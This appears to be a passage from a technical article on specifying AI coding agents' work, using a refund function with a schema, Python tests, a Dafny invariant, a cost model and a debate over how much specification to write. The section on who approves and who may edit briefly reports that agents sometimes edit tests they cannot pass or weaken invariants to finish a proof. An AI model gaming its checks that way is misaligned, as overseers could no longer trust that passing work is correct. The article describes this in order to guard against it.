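required: [payment_id, request_id, amount, currency]
properties:
  amount: { type: integer, minimum: 1, maximum: 50000 }
  currency: { enum: [EUR, USD] }
```

A validator would reject a refund of 600 euros. But it examines one request at a time, so it would accept three refunds of 400 euros against a payment of 500. It would also accept a refund in dollars to someone who paid in euros. The tests cover that mistake and the cases people might disagree about:

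```python
def test_repeated_request():
    p = Payment(paid=10000, currency="EUR")
    refund(p, 4000, "EUR", request_id="r1")
    refund(p, 4000, "EUR", request_id="r1")
    assert p.refunded == 4000

def test_two_equal_refunds():
    p = Payment(paid=10000, currency="EUR")
    refund(p, 4000, "EUR", request_id="r1")
    refund(p, 4000, "EUR", request_id="r2")
    assert p.refunded == 8000

def test_payment_in_dispute():
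    p = Payment(paid=10000, currency="EUR", in_dispute=True)
    assert refund(p, 4000, "EUR", request_id="r1") == "ask_support"
    assert p.refunded == 0

def test_wrong_currency():
    p = Payment(paid=10000, currency="EUR")
    assert refund(p, 4000, "USD", request_id="r1") == "rejected"
    assert p.refunded == 0
```

The first two tests are both needed because a program that recognised repeats by their amount would pass the first but refuse to pay a customer for the second of two shirts returned at the same price. The `request_id` distinguishes a repeat from a new request because it stays the same when a computer resends a request. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* includes the same rule in its example specification for bank transfers. The specification also requires that a failed transfer change neither account and that no transfer create or destroy money.

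The last piece is the invariant that refunds never exceed the payment. It is the only part for which the agent has to supply a proof, here in Dafny:

```dafny
class Payment {
  const paid: int
  var refunded: int

  ghost predicate Valid() reads this {
    0 <= refunded <= paid
  }

  method Refund(amount: int) returns (ok: bool)
    requires Valid() && amount > 0
    modifies this
    ensures Valid()
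    ensures refunded == old(refunded) + (if ok then amount else 0)
  {
    ok := amount <= paid - refunded;
    if ok { refunded := refunded + amount; }
  }
}
```

`Valid` states the invariant. The second `ensures` line matters just as much, because without it the method could approve a refund, reset `refunded` to 0 and still satisfy the invariant. The schema's minimum of 1 guarantees the precondition that the amount is positive. A method that refused every refund would verify in Dafny but fail the first two tests.

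The proof covers only the shop's own record of refunds. If the surrounding code records 40 euros but sends the card company a request to pay 400, Dafny won't detect the error. The proof also assumes that the program handles one refund at a time. Two servers that read the same record at the same moment could each approve the last 60 euros, so the code needs a lock on the record, and a programmer has to check that it uses one.

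Proving the dispute rule as well would add little, because tests can cover the few recognisable cases it concerns, and a proof would have to assume that the bank reports disputes correctly.

### Who approves and who may edit

The agent can write the code and add its own tests, but it shouldn't be able to change the prose, the schema, the four tests, or the part of the Dafny class above the method's body. Otherwise, an agent that can't complete the proof could delete `<= paid`, much as some agents edit tests they can't pass. *Specula* (2026), which has agents write formal models of existing systems, warns that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal may weaken invariants to reach it.

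Approval also has to involve a real check. *Human-in-the-loop theater*, an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' regular survey of techniques, describes keeping a person in the process as an empty approval step. Asking the shop owner to sign off a Dafny class would come close to this, since even programmers miss many faults in contracts. The owner can instead confirm computed examples, such as "The customer paid 100 euros and has had 60 back. A request for 50 more is refused." The programmer then checks the class itself.

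### A change request

Three months later, the owner decides to give customers an extra 5 euros when a parcel arrives late. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* says a change should go into the specification before the code, and calls this the hardest discipline to sustain. Here the change affects all four formats.

The owner adds a sentence to the prose:

```
If a parcel arrived late, add 5 euros or dollars to the refund,
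once per payment.
```

"Once per payment" is a new decision. Without it, a customer who returned three items separately might receive 15 euros. The schema gets an optional field that allows only two values:

```yaml
  compensation: { enum: [0, 500] }
```

A new test gives the expected result for a customer who returns everything:

```python
def test_late_parcel():
    p = Payment(paid=10000, currency="EUR")
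    refund(p, 10000, "EUR", request_id="r1", compensation=500)
    assert p.refunded == 10000
    assert p.compensated == 500
```

The invariant is where a hasty edit could do damage. This customer gets 105 euros back on a payment of 100, so an agent might propose `refunded <= paid + 500`. That is too weak, because it allows an extra 5 euros on any refund, whether or not the parcel was late. A separate total avoids the problem:

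```dafny
    0 <= refunded <= paid && 0 <= compensated <= 500
```

The old rule stays the same, and the new one limits the compensation no matter how many requests arrive. The method also needs a postcondition that records each compensation, like the existing one for refunds. If the owner had instead written a test that expected `refunded` to be 10500, no program could have satisfied both the test and the old invariant. That conflict would have shown that the request changed an existing rule as well as adding a feature.

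The owner approves the sentence, the field and the test, and the programmer approves the Dafny lines. The agent waits for both approvals before it edits the code, runs all five tests and repeats the proof.

O'Reilly's article recommends deleting design prose once tests and invariants express the same thing, because agents may otherwise try to follow both an outdated description and the current code. The shop could drop a paragraph explaining how the function compares request numbers, but it should keep "Never paying twice matters more than speed", because that priority also applies to cases nobody has tested.

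### When more structure is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help decide how far to go. If W is the cost of writing and approving the specification, p the chance that a serious error gets through, and C the cost of that error, then

expected cost = W + p × C

The following table compares the refund function with a throwaway script that renames copies of product photos. All the numbers are invented. An error costs $50 in the script and $20,000 in the refund function. W and p are the same for both programs, to isolate the effect of the cost of an error.

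| What the person writes | W | p | Script | Refund function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | $10 | 20% | **$20** | $4,010 |
| Prose, schema and tests | $100 | 5% | $102.50 | $1,100 |
| All of these and a proved invariant | $500 | 1% | $500.50 | **$700** |

Prose is cheapest for the script, and the full combination is cheapest for the refund function. The choice flips where the extra writing costs as much as the errors it prevents:

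C = (W₂ − W₁) / (p₁ − p₂)

Adding the schema and tests pays for itself if an error costs more than $600 (90 / 0.15), and adding the proof pays for itself if an error costs more than $10,000 (400 / 0.04).

These thresholds depend heavily on the model. If a stronger model lowers the three chances to 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the refund function's expected costs become $410, $300 and $600, so the tests are still worthwhile but the proof isn't. Cheaper proofs would instead lower the second threshold. With the original chances, cutting the cost of the full combination from $500 to $200 would bring it down to $2,500.

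Proofs are taking less money and time. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs and tries to verify them, at an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program. People needed five months to specify and verify one parser for security certificates, though that was a real project and not a benchmark exercise. ahelwer.ca's *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes an old rule of thumb that exhaustively checking a small model of a system gives perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort. The author thinks this trade-off may no longer hold after the improvements in automated proving in mid-2026.

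The agent's bill is usually a small part of W. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified in 2,700 runs. Cutting a full specification to a short user story raised the cost per run by 29.7%. Runs at the highest thinking effort averaged about 56 cents, so a saving of that size is worth less than 20 cents, far less than the cost of a person's time to write the missing sections. Shortening the specification had no clear effect on success, but the model solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time, which left almost no room for an effect.

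Smékal's results also suggest that, when time is short, Given-When-Then cases are more useful to write than general success criteria for the same behaviour. The agent took 7% more steps when the cases were removed, while removing the criteria made no measurable difference.

Having agents write more of the specification costs more, but the increase is still small in absolute terms. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agent that wrote the specification cost between $0.25 and $3.16 per task, depending on the model. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that extracted a behavioural specification before writing tests from it used 38% more tokens than agents that wrote the tests directly.

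*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that frequent use of agents justifies more work on specifications, because work done once can serve many tasks. This reasoning applies to parts of a specification that other tasks can reuse, such as a schema for currencies, but less to the test for disputed payments, which helps only with refunds.

Very small jobs may take less time or effort without an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of the developers worked without one when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

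### Minimal structure or detailed specifications first

In April 2026, Thoughtworks (2026) saw two camps emerging among software teams. One relies on ever more capable agents and gives them minimal structure, while the other prefers defined workflows and detailed specifications.

The best argument for minimal specifications is that it is easier to find out what is wrong by looking at a working program than by trying to foresee everything. In *Spec-Driven Development Is Back. But Not How You Think*, Terhorst-North and Adzic favour quick rounds of feedback. They compare attempts to turn a whole specification into a product in one go with the CASE tools of past decades, which sold well to large companies and then disappointed them. Better models strengthen this argument. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome.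 If it does so reliably, much of a long specification only repeats what the agent would have done anyway.

The other camp replies that the agent will make every decision left open, whether or not the person has thought about it. freeCodeCamp presents a written specification as a way to force people to decide first. O'Reilly's article adds that a short prompt only seems to save effort, because someone has to judge the result again after every correction. Running a test repeats the same check each time with almost no effort. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI has made executable specifications easy enough to write first by default, though people still have to check that they match what was meant.

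Which side is right depends largely on whether someone would notice a wrong decision in time. Quick feedback is a good method for the photos because a badly named one is obvious and the owner can run the script again. It is a poor method for the refunds because a demonstration won't show that a lost reply can lead to a second refund, and hundreds of customers may have been paid twice before anyone finds the error in the accounts.

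The number of people involved matters too. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes his Thoughtworks colleague Chris Ford, who thinks one enthusiastic team can make almost anything work with agents because its members share background knowledge and review one another's code. Two hundred people can't work that way, so they need to write down more of what a small team would settle in conversation.

InfoQ's article recommends deciding project by project, with specifications for complex, regulated or long-lived systems and none for throwaway scripts or tasks the model reliably gets right on the first attempt. This is a sensible starting point, but it can be too coarse. The refund function's error messages need no specification, while a throwaway script that deletes old photos needs at least one firm limit, a backup folder it has no permission to change.
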